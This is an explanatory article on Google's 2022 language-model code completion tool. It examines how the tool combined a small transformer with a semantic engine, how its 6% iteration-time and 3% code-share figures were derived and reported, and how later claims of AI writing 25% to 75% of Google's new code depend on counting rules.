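# Google's internal AI code completion of 2022 and its productivity figures

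## How the 2022 code completion tool worked

Code completion is a feature of programming editors that suggests how to continue the code at the cursor. The suggestion appears in a menu or as grey text, and the programmer accepts it with one keystroke. In July 2022, Google described a version that combined a language model with its older rule-based software, and that more than 10,000 of its engineers were using. Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022), in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, credited the tool with about 3% of new code and a 6% cut in coding iteration time, the time between builds and tests.

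Conventional completion runs on a semantic engine: rule-based software that holds a codebase's types, names and grammar and can check whether a suggestion is valid. Suppose a programmer at an online shop is writing in the language Java and has got this far:

```
Money due = order.
```

`Money` is the type of `due`, meaning the kind of value it can hold. The dot after `order` means that one of the operations belonging to `order` comes next. The semantic engine looks up the definition of `order`, which may be in another file, and lists the operations it finds there alphabetically: `cancel`, `items`, `shipTo`, `taxCode`, `totalPrice`, `trackingNumber`. The programmer wants `totalPrice`, which is fifth in the list.

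Aye (2020) pointed out in *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* that grammar and type rules yield every valid suggestion but no information about which one is likely. This limitation helps explain why a semantic engine, which relies on those rules, usually suggests only one token (a single name or symbol). If 50 names are valid at each of five successive positions, there are more than 300 million valid sequences, and the rules give no reason to prefer any of them.

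A language model supplies the missing likelihoods. It gives a sequence of tokens a probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it:

p(t₁ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The model learns these probabilities from existing code. The transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, computes them through self-attention, which relates the tokens in the input to one another. A model's tokens are usually fragments of words, smaller than a semantic engine's tokens, so the model takes several steps to write a name like `trackingNumber`.

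Because a model assigns a probability to every continuation, it can continue past the first name to the end of the line and beyond, but the result may not be valid. *Copiloting the Copilots* (Wei, Xia and Zhang, 2023) gives an example from automated bug repair in which a model put more than 90% of its probability on the method name `asString`, which did not exist for that object, and only 0.2% on the fragment that led to the right name.

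GitHub, the code-hosting company, put a similar tool, Copilot, on general sale to individual developers for $10 a month on 21 June 2022, five weeks before Google's post (GitHub, 2022). Copilot's initial model came from OpenAI and had 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to *StarCoder* (2023). OpenAI trained its Codex models, the family behind Copilot, on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

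Most of the code Google's engineers write has not been available to train outside models. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes the code's heavy reliance on in-house libraries and infrastructure. The vast majority of it sits in one shared repository, or "monorepo". *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that in January 2015 the repository held about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, and more than 25,000 developers worked in it. Colleagues review changes against written style guides before they go in, so the code is unusually clean training data. But nearly everyone works on the latest version, and on a typical workday in that period people submitted 16,000 changes and automated systems another 24,000, so a model trained on a month-old copy is already out of date.

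The tool came out of a two-year collaboration between Google Core, whose teams look after the company's developer tools, and the Brain Team at Google Research. Code completion was the first use of language models that Google deployed for its programmers. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, give practical reasons for starting with completion: code serves as training data, programmers had used word-level completion for years, and counting the characters that AI contributes gives at least a rough measure of impact.

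### A small model, for speed

Google's model had about 0.5 billion parameters, roughly 1/24 the size of Copilot's first model. It was an encoder-decoder transformer, a network in which one part, the encoder, processes the input and another, the decoder, produces the output one token at a time. The input was roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of code surrounding the cursor.

To train the model, the team took code from the repository, hid the rest of a line and some of the lines after it, and had the model fill in the missing code. In the shop example, a training case might break off at `order.` and hide `totalPrice(currency);` plus the next few lines. Hiding the later lines makes training more like actual use, because an engineer halfway through a function has often not written them yet. A model that always saw those lines in training would come to rely on them.

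A single model covered eight languages: C++, Java, Python, Go, TypeScript, Kotlin, Dart and Proto (Google's notation for structured data). Tabachnyk and Nikolov found that it did at least as well on each language as a dedicated model, so separate models were unnecessary.

The decoder produced its suggestions by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial sequences at each step, extends them by one token and drops the rest (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024, *Full Line Code Completion*). For example, suppose that after `order.` the model gives the fragment `track` a probability of 0.45 and `total` 0.40, and that the best next fragment has a probability of 0.3 after `track` but 0.9 after `total`. A search that always took the most probable fragment would choose `track` and end up with a sequence with a probability of 0.135. Beam search keeps both candidates for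 another step and finds `totalPrice`, with a probability of 0.36.

For multi-line suggestions, the team ran the single-line model repeatedly, using learned thresholds to decide whether to predict the next line.

Google's model had half a billion parameters, although a model 24 times larger was already on the market. Tabachnyk and Nikolov considered this size a good compromise, because larger models give better suggestions but are slower and need more computing power. Speed matters because code completion has to keep up with the programmer's typing. Results must arrive within 100 milliseconds to feel instantaneous, a limit that Aye takes from research on user experience. The model ran on TPUs, Google's own machine-learning chips, with a median response time of about 40 milliseconds, and the team kept the whole completion, including validity checks, under 100. Google later moved to larger models,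 once it had found ways to limit the delay. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, also had to fit its model on customers' own computers, and the model that Semenkin and colleagues describe has only 100 million parameters.

### Three ways of joining the model to the semantic engine

The simplest combination only reorders the engine's menu. When the programmer types `order.`, the editor sends requests to the semantic engine and the model at the same time. The engine returns its six names. The model returns whole lines, and the system uses only the first name in each, say `totalPrice`, `total` and `taxAmount`. It then places at most three names that appear on both lists at the top of the menu. Here only `totalPrice` is on both lists, so it moves from fifth place to first. `total` and `taxAmount` do not exist in this codebase, so they never appear in the menu. The re-ranking adds no delay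 because the two requests run in parallel and the model usually returns its results first.

Among the completions that engineers accepted, re-ranking had moved the chosen item up in 28% of cases and down in 0.4%. These figures omit any cases where re-ranking pushed the right name so far down that an engineer gave up on the menu and typed it out. But upward moves outnumbered downward ones 70 to one, so re-ranking probably helped overall even if many such failures went uncounted. Engineers also typed over 10% fewer characters before accepting a completion, which also suggests that it helped.

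Re-ranking cannot produce an invalid name, since every entry comes from the engine. Whole-line suggestions can, and there the engine acts as a filter. The model writes the rest of the line, and the engine checks it before the programmer sees anything. The usual checks ask whether each name refers to something that exists, whether a call has the right number of inputs, and whether the types fit:

| Line proposed after `Money due = order.` | Outcome of the check |
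|---|---|
| `total();` | Invalid: `order` has no such operation |
| `totalPrice();` | Invalid: the operation needs a currency |
| `taxCode();` | Invalid: the result is text, and `due` must hold `Money` |
| `totalPrice(currency);` | Valid |

Errors like the `total()` one are common in a busy shared repository. A colleague may have renamed the operation yesterday, after the team trained the model on code that used the old name. The engine works from the current code, so it catches the error. To do so within the time limit, it runs in the same data centres as the model and uses stored syntax trees, which map the code's structure, instead of analysing every file afresh.

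In Go, about 8% of the model's suggestions contained compilation errors, and the checks removed 80% of those suggestions. This reduced the share of broken suggestions engineers saw from about one in twelve to about one in sixty, assuming the filter discarded few good ones. Tabachnyk and Nikolov give no figure for good suggestions lost, but Semenkin and colleagues, whose filter checks for much the same faults, report losing 1% of valuable suggestions in their own product. Later work also supports the choice of checks. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues found that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript were failed type checks and only 6% were syntax errors.

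In the remaining combination, the model completes the line from the item highlighted in the menu. If the programmer opens the menu after `order.` and highlights `totalPrice`, the editor shows `totalPrice(currency);` next to the cursor, with the argument filled in. If the programmer moves down to `trackingNumber`, the model continues from there instead. This is most useful to programmers exploring an unfamiliar library, because they get the engine's reliable list of what exists and the model's guess at how to use it. Google published no separate results for this combination.

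As a next step, Tabachnyk and Nikolov proposed that the model and engine alternate on long predictions, with the engine checking the code as the model writes it and offering valid continuations. Others have since built such systems, with mixed results. Wei and colleagues used one to fix more Java bugs than earlier tools had. Mündler and colleagues more than halved compilation errors in TypeScript and reported modest gains in the share of programs that worked. But Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, reran that method on the same six models and found that it usually reduced the share of working programs. On one standard set of problems, the strongest model solved 82.3% without it and 72.3% with it.

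The trouble arose because the checker covered only part of the language. It rejected some valid code and so forced the model to write improbable text, and the model often ran out of time before it could recover. In a separate experiment with a complete checker that enforced only syntax, the constraint helped, and it helped a small model far more than a large one. Google's 2022 arrangement was cruder, but it checked each suggestion after the model had written it, so a mistaken rejection lost only that suggestion and did not affect how the model wrote the others.

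### Acceptance with and without the checks

The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions visible for more than 750 milliseconds that users accepted. Over the first six weeks of semantic checking, the rate for single-line suggestions grew by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.3 in languages without the checks. Tabachnyk and Nikolov describe the larger rise as "presumably due to increased user trust".

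Filtering alone explains only a small part of the rise. If engineers never accept broken code, removing six or seven bad suggestions in every 100 raises the acceptance rate by about 7%, because the same number of acceptances comes from a smaller total. But 1.9 is about 46% higher than 1.3, and the checks would have had to discard nearly a third of all suggestions to produce that difference. The Go figures are far below that. Either engineers accepted the remaining suggestions more readily because they trusted them more, or something else affected acceptance in those languages.

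The comparison cannot separate the two, because it sets some languages against others and nobody assigned the checks at random. The 1.3 shows that acceptance was also rising for reasons unrelated to checking, and those reasons need not have been equally strong in every language. Different languages also have different programmers doing different work. Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, later analysed a million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 Google developers. The odds of acceptance were 31% higher for developers whom Google had certified in the style of the language, and 21% lower in files of test code. A change in the share of suggestions going to certified developers or to test files during those six weeks would have moved the acceptance rate without any change in trust.

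The trust explanation is still plausible. Brown and colleagues interviewed 12 Google developers, and most mentioned the quality of suggestions when asked what shaped their trust. One said that the more errors they saw, the less they would trust the tool. To measure the effect, Google would have had to turn the checks on for a random half of the engineers working in the same language, and the 2022 post reports no such test.

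## What Google measured in 2022 and how it was read

For the tool as a whole, Google did have a control group. Over three months and across eight languages, Tabachnyk and Nikolov compared more than 10,000 engineers who used the tool with a group who did not. They wanted evidence that went beyond how productive programmers felt and how many suggestions they accepted. Among engineers who saw single-line suggestions, coding iteration time was 6% shorter. The other results came separately for single-line and multi-line suggestions:

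| Measure | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers using it | over 10,000 | over 5,000 |
| Share of all new code, in characters | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 34% |
| Average characters per accepted suggestion | 21 | 73 |
| Reduction in coding iteration time | 6% | none reported |

The acceptance rate of "25–34%" that Google quoted combines two rates, 25% for single-line suggestions and 34% for multi-line ones, and does not express uncertainty or variation between engineers. The 3% of new code is roughly the sum of 2.6% from single-line suggestions and 0.6% from multi-line ones, although only about half as many engineers had multi-line suggestions. If the 0.6% covers only those engineers, and they wrote half of the larger group's code, the share for everyone was nearer 2.9%.

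Tabachnyk and Nikolov do not say whether pasted text counts as new code. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that Google used later, which divides accepted characters by the sum of accepted characters, typed characters and pastes of under 1,000 characters. It is unclear whether the 2022 figures follow this rule.

A larger gap is that Tabachnyk and Nikolov do not say how big the control group was or how Google chose its members. If the users were volunteers, they may have differed from the control group in ways that affect iteration time, such as the kind of code they were writing. Random assignment would deal with this problem. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues report using it in a later experiment on the same tool, with over 2,500 engineers in each group for two weeks. The 2022 comparison may have been just as careful,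 but readers cannot check.

The 2022 results also include no measure of finished work. The closest they come is the time between builds and tests. Google could have counted the changelists each engineer submitted per month, as it did in later research. A changelist is Google's term for a self-contained code change that colleagues review and the engineer submits as a unit.

### What "90% confidence" means

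Tabachnyk and Nikolov report the 6% "at a 90% confidence level". This means if the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large in at most one comparison in ten. The more common 95% level allows one in twenty. Neither level gives the probability that the tool works or corrects for a badly chosen control group.

Google published no confidence interval for the 6% figure, but the reported confidence level allows a rough reconstruction. A result that is significant at the 90% level has a 90% confidence interval that excludes zero. If the interval is symmetrical, it lies somewhere between 0% and 12%. Researchers often quote 90% because a result fails at 95%. If that happened here, the lower end was below 1% and the upper end above 11%. An interval that wide would be surprising with 10,000 engineers, unless iteration times vary enormously or the control group was small.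 Google may instead use 90% as its standard level, in which case the interval could be much narrower.

On 6 September 2022, six weeks after publication, Google corrected the post by removing a statement that the tool had reduced context switches, because it could not confirm that the reduction was statistically significant. In software work, a context switch usually means leaving one activity for another.

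The correction did not change the 6% figure, but it shows that Google examined at least two outcomes. Testing more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. If a tool affects neither of two independent outcomes, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 90% confidence level is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Tabachnyk and Nikolov do not list all the outcomes they tested.

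Most readers saw the figures without these qualifications. Zavrel (2022), in the monthly newsletter *Trends in AI*, led with the news that a language model was writing 3% of Google's new code. InfoQ's *Google Published Results on How ML-Enhanced Code Compilation Could Improve Developers’ Productivity* repeated the 6% without mentioning the control group or the confidence level. It also confused completion with compilation, the translation of code into a form a computer can run. In *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, published in January 2023, Jeff Dean, who then led Google Research, presented the 6% as an effect of the tool, without qualification. Dean (2023) was more precise about the share of code, giving 2.6% for "a cohort of 10,000 Google software developers".

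### How 25% acceptance fits with 2.6% of code

The 25% acceptance rate for single-line completion is the share of suggestions that developers accepted, not the share of code the tool wrote. Accepted suggestions supplied 260 of every 10,000 characters of new code, or 2.6%. At 21 characters each, that is about 12 acceptances, which at a 25% rate would take about 50 suggestions that stayed on screen long enough to count.

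Fifty suggestions in 10,000 characters is one for every 200 characters. If a line of code averages 40 characters, an engineer saw one countable suggestion every five lines, accepted one in four, and got about half a line from each:

1/5 × 1/4 × 21/40 ≈ 2.6%

Even if engineers had accepted every suggestion they saw, the tool would have written only about 10% of their code. To write a larger share, it had to make more suggestions or longer ones.

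Multi-line suggestions were much rarer. For every 10,000 characters of code, engineers saw two or three of them and accepted fewer than one on average, which contributed 60 characters. The learned thresholds for continuing to another line may help explain why engineers accepted a larger share of these than of single-line suggestions. A team can raise its acceptance rate by showing only the safest suggestions, but they will contribute less code.

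Meta reported a slightly lower acceptance rate than Google, but a larger share of code written by its tool. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) describes CodeCompose, a similar tool that Meta built for its own engineers on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The paper reports that 16,000 engineers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions, a rate it calls comparable to Google's and GitHub's. It also reports that CodeCompose wrote 8% of changed code, "higher than the 3% reported by Google". To reach a larger share with a lower acceptance rate, Meta must have shown more suggestions for the same amount of code, shown longer ones, or counted differently, so the 8% does not establish that its suggestions were better.

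Some readers thought Google's numbers were too small, including commenters on a post by Grace (2022) about a survey of machine-learning researchers on LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed. One, who used OpenAI's Codex and enjoyed it, called the numbers "radically low" and would have expected both a higher share of code and more users. Another suggested that access might be limited, since Google had at least 100,000 coders and only 10,000 were using the tool. This commenter reasoned that if users accepted about a quarter of completions, and there was roughly one completion per line, wider adoption alone could bring the tool's share to at least a quarter of all new code.

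That conclusion would follow if the 3% were a share of all the code written at Google. The users, a tenth of the coders, would then have gotten about 30% of their own code from the tool, and extending it to everyone would bring the whole company to that rate. But Tabachnyk and Nikolov describe their figures as measurements of the engineers using the tool, and Dean also ties the 2.6% to that group. If the tool wrote 2.6% of its users' code, giving it to the other 90,000 coders would raise the company-wide share only to 2.6%.

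The frequency of suggestions also counts against the commenter's reading. Users would have had to see about 500 suggestions per 10,000 characters for single-line completion to supply 26% of their code. That is two for every 40-character line, rather than the one the commenter had assumed.

Tabachnyk and colleagues report that the share had passed a quarter by March 2025, but after Google had changed the tool a good deal. Chandra and Tabachnyk credit larger models, better selection of the code given to the model, training on records of what engineers accepted, rejected and corrected, and changes to the interface. Less than three years before March 2025, a third commenter in the LessWrong thread had called the first 3% "low hanging fruit" and expected the share to take a while to rise much further, though it might be vastly higher in 10 to 20 years.

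### How much time a 6% cut saves

The 6% reduction applies only to time spent in coding iterations. Engineers also review colleagues' code, plan, investigate faults and go to meetings. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them in coding iterations. A 6% cut saves 36 minutes, or 1.5% of the week. If iterations take up 20 hours, the saving is 72 minutes, or 3%.

| Hours in coding iterations, out of 40 | Time saved | Share of the week |
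|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 minutes | 1.5% |
| 20 | 72 minutes | 3% |
| 40 | 144 minutes | 6% |

These calculations assume that the number of iterations stays the same. If the engineer's 10 hours consist of 100 six-minute iterations, the tool shortens each to about five minutes and 38 seconds. Six or seven extra iterations to fix mistakes in accepted suggestions would then use up the time saved. Engineers might also test smaller pieces of work more often, which would shorten each iteration without finishing anything sooner. The number of iterations per changelist would help show whether either happened, but Tabachnyk and Nikolov do not report it.

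The tool could also help outside the iterations. An engineer who gets the right function name from it may not need to search the documentation. Fewer context switches would have been some evidence of this, so removing the claim about them was more than a minor correction.

A saving of 1.5% or 3% would still be worthwhile across thousands of engineers. Tabachnyk and Nikolov judged the 6% to be about what Google usually sees from "transformational features", such as an important new framework. Such features typically reach only some engineers, whereas code completion could help with most major languages.

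The result also came up in early discussions of whether AI was speeding up its own development. *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a list from the end of 2022, gives 11 examples, including Nvidia's use of machine learning to design circuits for its chips and DeepMind's discovery of faster ways to multiply matrices. It includes Google's code completion because some of the engineers who used it were "presumably working in AI". That is a reasonable guess, but it supports only a small effect. The tool directly saved most of these engineers no more than a few per cent of their week, and faster typing does little to provide the experiments and computing power that AI research also needs.

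### Why GitHub's 55% is a different quantity

GitHub's trial of Copilot produced a far larger number. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork between 15 May and 20 June 2022. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript. Timing ended when the code passed 12 automatic tests, which the participants could see. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

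Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the trial gives strong evidence of a benefit on this task but an imprecise estimate of its size. Four people, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes, and the result held up when Peng and colleagues left them out.

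Random assignment makes this a clearer test than Google's published comparison, although dropouts weaken it somewhat. The averages cover only people who finished, and 15 of the 50 controls and 10 of the 45 people in the Copilot group did not. If the slowest programmers gave up, leaving them out makes the control group look faster than it was and the benefit look smaller. Five people in the Copilot group also started without the tool because they had not completed the sign-up. Peng and colleagues did not measure code quality beyond the tests.

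Google's 6% and GitHub's 55% measure different things and shouldn't be treated as competing estimates of what AI does for programmers. GitHub timed participants working alone on one complete task, from a short specification, with a bonus for speed. Google timed the intervals between builds and tests during three months of ordinary work, much of it in a very large existing codebase. The tools differed too. Copilot could suggest entire functions, while Google tied its 6% to single-line suggestions.

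Both figures could be right even for the same tool. If it cut the time spent on small, self-contained programs by 55.8%, and an engineer spent 11% of their coding time on such programs, it would save 6% of their coding time overall, even if it didn't help with anything else. The work of Google's engineers probably did not divide so neatly, but a large effect on a favourable task can become a small one in daily work.

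One commentator who compared the two results advised against taking them too seriously until there were many more independent experiments. The commentator cited publication bias, the broader failure of published findings to replicate, and how easy the task was. The last reason applies mainly to the Copilot trial. Publication bias is a fair worry about both, since each company was evaluating its own tool and GitHub was about to put Copilot on general sale.

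### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

GitHub also had evidence about what acceptance rates measure. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) compared what Copilot users said about their productivity with records of how they used the tool. The researchers thought persistence, meaning how far accepted code stayed in place, might be the better guide. They were surprised to find that the acceptance rate tracked reported productivity more closely.

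Their explanation is that "coding is not typing". A suggestion can help even a programmer who accepts it and then rewrites it, because it may supply the right function or a structure to start from. On this view, the share of characters a tool contributes doesn't measure all of its value, so Google's 2.6% could understate how useful engineers found the tool.

But people who like a tool may both accept more of its suggestions and give it more credit, whether or not they finish sooner. The Copilot trial gives a reason to be wary of self-reported productivity gains. Afterwards, Peng and colleagues asked the people who had spent an hour using Copilot how much it had increased their productivity. They showed the control group a one-minute demonstration and asked how much it would have helped. Both groups' estimates averaged 35%, well short of the measured 55.8%.

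## How the reported AI share of code rose from 3% to 75%

Google's figure of about 3% in July 2022 was the first in a series. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI completed 50% of code characters and that engineers accepted 37% of its suggestions. On an earnings call that October, Pichai (2024), the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that the share fell by about half in under five months, although Pichai presented his as a sign of progress.

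The later figures also came from executives. Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) lists "well over 30 percent" from Pichai in April 2025, "nearly half" from the chief financial officer late that year, and 75% from Pichai at Cloud Next, a Google conference, in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) dates the 75% figure to a statement on 22 April. Pichai described that code as AI-generated and approved by engineers, and said the share had been 50% the previous autumn.

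| Date | Who gave the figure | AI share | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Google's engineers | about 3% | Characters; treatment of pasted text not stated |
| June 2024 | Google's engineers | 50% | Characters, leaving out pasted text |
| October 2024 | Pichai | more than 25% | Unpublished |
| March 2025 | Google's engineers | 28.7% | Characters, including most pasted text |
| March 2025 | Google's engineers | 70.6% | Characters, leaving out pasted text |
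| April 2025 | Pichai | well over 30% | Unpublished |
| Late 2025 | Chief financial officer | nearly half | Unpublished |
| April 2026 | Pichai | 75% | Unpublished |

### Pasted text and the counting rule

Chandra and Tabachnyk's 50% figure is the number of characters engineers accepted from AI divided by the total they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. This means engineers accepted as many characters from AI as they typed.

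Tabachnyk and colleagues later used a rule that also includes short pastes in the denominator, but not copies of whole files. They measured the tool over four weeks in March 2025 and found that AI wrote 28.7% of the code with pastes in the denominator and 70.6% without them.

Together, the two percentages show how much engineers pasted. For every 100 characters they accepted from AI:

100 / (100 + typed) = 0.706, so typed ≈ 42

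100 / (100 + 42 + pasted) = 0.287, so pasted ≈ 207

For every 100 characters engineers accepted from the tool, they typed about 42 and pasted about 207.

Whether to count pasted text depends on the question. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring how much typing AI has taken over, since engineers would not have typed that text anyway, while including it makes sense for measuring where the text in new code comes from. Even then the result is approximate. If an engineer copies a function from a chatbot into the editor, the published rule appears to count it as pasted text, so the 28.7% may miss some code that AI wrote. On the other hand, neither rule subtracts suggestions that an engineer accepts and later deletes.

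The early growth is hard to measure because the 2022 post does not specify whether its figures include pasted text. If they do, the comparable figure for March 2025 is 28.7%, about nine times the 3.2% that single-line and multi-line suggestions contributed in 2022. If they don't, the comparable figure is 70.6%, about 22 times the 2022 share.

### How 50% in June could be a quarter in October

The treatment of pastes could also explain the apparent fall in 2024. In March 2025, the share was 70.6% without pastes and 28.7% with them, a ratio of about 0.41. Applying that ratio to the 50% share of June 2024 gives about 20%. If the share without pastes rose steadily between those two dates, it was about 60% in late October 2024. Applying the ratio to that gives about 25%, which is close to what Pichai told investors.

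This explanation is an inference, since Pichai did not say how the code was counted. It assumes that his figure included pasted code and that engineers pasted in the same proportion throughout. The share could also have been lower because "all new code at Google" may cover people who did not use the completion tool or who worked in other editors. But the March 2025 figures support the explanation, because 28.7% fits between "more than a quarter" in October and "well over 30 percent" in April, while 70.6% is far above both.

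The meaning of the April 2025 figure is less clear because outlets described it differently. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported it as the number of employees who accepted AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that developers used AI suggestions in nearly one in three code changes. The investor site Alpha Spread summarised it as the share of checked-in code that "involves AI assistance".

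These readings can give very different percentages. Suppose engineers submit ten changelists of 1,000 characters each, and three of them each contain one accepted suggestion of 62 characters. AI has assisted with 30% of the changelists but written only 186 of the 10,000 characters, or 1.9%. That June, Pichai did little to clarify which reading was right when he described the figure on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*) as roughly 30% of code using "AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is".

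### What improved in the completion tool

Whatever the right denominator, engineers were accepting far more text from the tool in 2025 than in 2022. If the 2022 figures included pastes, the published numbers allow a rough breakdown of the growth:

| | July 2022 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown per 10,000 characters of code | 52 | 103 |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 45% |
| Characters per accepted suggestion | 24 | 62 |
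| AI share of code | 3.2% | 28.7% |

The 2022 column combines single-line and multi-line suggestions. By this calculation, engineers in 2025 saw about twice as many suggestions as in 2022, accepted them nearly twice as often, and got two and a half times as much text from each. If the 2022 figures excluded pasted text, the comparable AI share for 2025 is 70.6%, and suggestions became about five times as frequent.

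Tabachnyk and colleagues aimed to raise the AI share of code while keeping the acceptance rate steady, because they treated acceptance as a sign of quality and of how much the tool annoyed people. They describe the process as a funnel. Each pause in an engineer's typing is an opportunity to suggest code, which is lost if the model's confidence is too low or the suggestion is late, poor, or unnoticed.

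The 2022 model was kept to half a billion parameters so that it would be fast. Tabachnyk and colleagues do not give the size of its successor. To keep it fast enough, they capped the output at 128 tokens and used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together instead of producing them one at a time. They also chose the smallest model they could and made up for some of the lost quality with better training data.

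That data came from keystroke-by-keystroke records of Google's engineers editing code. The 2022 model had trained on repository code with pieces hidden, but finished code is a poor match for the unfinished code a completion tool works on. As they work, engineers leave brackets open, call functions that do not exist yet and stop halfway through names. Keystroke histories let a model train on code in that state.

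Another gain came from reusing earlier predictions. Suppose the engineer in the shop example types `order.` and the model begins to predict `totalPrice(currency);`, but the engineer types `to` before the prediction arrives. A simple system discards the prediction because the input has changed, then requests a new one, so a fast typist may never see a suggestion. Google's newer system reuses the prediction if it still matches what the engineer has typed, and here it shows the rest, `talPrice(currency);`.

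Reusing earlier answers also keeps suggestions stable. Tabachnyk and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests `Build()` after the engineer types B, then switches to `Bundle()` after the u. This can happen because the extra letter changes how the text divides into tokens. The system shows the oldest answer that still matches, so `Build()` stays on screen. It also runs at most two requests per engineer at a time and drops waiting requests that further typing has made outdated, so that one engineer's fast typing doesn't slow the tool for others.

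The system could answer 35% of requests by reusing earlier predictions. Median response time fell by 9%, the acceptance rate rose by 17%, and the AI share of code rose by 41% relative to its previous level. Tabachnyk and colleagues call it unusual to show more suggestions and also have engineers accept a larger proportion of them. Increasing one usually reduces the other.

The team also improved the input to the model, which grew from between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens in 2022 to as many as 8,000. This left room for code from elsewhere in the file and from other open files. The system puts the engineer's recent edits first, followed by passages that share words with the code around the cursor. It compares whole words and ignores capitalization, so it can match a function called `ComputeAnnualBalance()` with a variable called `annual_balance`. Each passage comes with the first line of the function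 or class that contains it, even if that line is far away in the file, to show where the passage belongs.

In the team's randomised experiment, the added context raised the AI share of code by 11% and the acceptance rate by 5%. It also made the median response 46% slower, and the tool showed 5% fewer suggestions. The higher acceptance rate nearly offset the drop in suggestions, so engineers accepted about as many as before. Most of the 11% increase must have come from longer suggestions, unless engineers also typed or pasted less.

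Rises of 41% and 11% compound to about 57%, but the AI share of code grew at least ninefold between 2022 and March 2025, so most of the growth had other causes. The larger model and its training data are the obvious candidates, but Tabachnyk and colleagues do not report how much each contributed.

### When agents write whole changes

Under the rule that gave 28.7%, better completion alone could not have raised the AI share to 75%. Engineers would also have had to paste much less. In March 2025, pastes made up 207 of every 349 characters, or 59%, so even if AI had written every character that engineers typed, its share would have reached only 41%.

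The figure could have passed that ceiling because, for example, engineers pasted less code or the executives used a rule that leaves out pasted code. Under that rule, the 75% reported in April 2026 would be only slightly higher than the 70.6% of a year earlier. Pichai's sequence of 25%, 50% and 75% indicates a much larger rise, if he used the same rule each time.

Agents are the most likely cause of such a rise. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing several files, running the tests and correcting its mistakes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Pichai called the company's way of working "truly agentic", with engineers supervising autonomous digital teams. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* quotes his blog post on a shift to "agentic workflows". Tabachnyk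 and colleagues, who class code completion as pair programming, had foreseen AI carrying out individual tasks and eventually whole projects, from planning to release, under human supervision.

The 2024 and 2025 rules are hard to apply to code written by agents. They compare the code an engineer accepts in the editor with the code the engineer types and pastes there. An agent may write a complete changelist while the engineer types only instructions, which are not code. If the agent copies 300 lines from another file, someone has to decide whether those lines count as AI-generated or pasted. If it writes three versions and discards two, the total depends on whether Google counts code when the agent writes it or when the engineer submits it.

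Agents can also raise the share without replacing any human work. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand. If AI takes over 75 of them, the AI share is 75% and the team produces as much code as before. If the team keeps writing its 100 lines and agents add 300, the share is also 75%, but there is four times as much code. The share doesn't show whether the extra lines are valuable features or tests and clean-up work that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

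The engineer's role has also changed. In 2022, accepting a typical single-line suggestion meant reading 21 characters and pressing a key. Approving an agent's changelist can mean reading hundreds of lines. Pichai used similar terms in 2024 ("reviewed and accepted") and 2026 ("approved"), but they may describe very different amounts of work.

### How others used the figure

An early report, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024), omits the word "new" from its headline but includes it in the article. Google's repository already held about two billion lines in 2015, so a quarter of all its code would be far more than a quarter of the code engineers had recently added.

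McKenna presented the figure as an answer to critics who accused technology companies of spending heavily on AI without showing any effect on productivity or savings. Pichai had encouraged this interpretation on the call by introducing the figure with the claim that AI was "boosting productivity and efficiency". By June 2025 he was distinguishing AI's share of code from engineering productivity. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that productivity, which he estimated had risen by 10%, mattered more.

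EconoTimes compared Google's 75% with a survey by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking software, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. The survey relied on estimates, included AI-assisted code as well as AI-generated code, and covered an earlier period, so the gap does not show that Google was that far ahead of the industry. EconoTimes concluded that nobody had measured the share for the industry as a whole.

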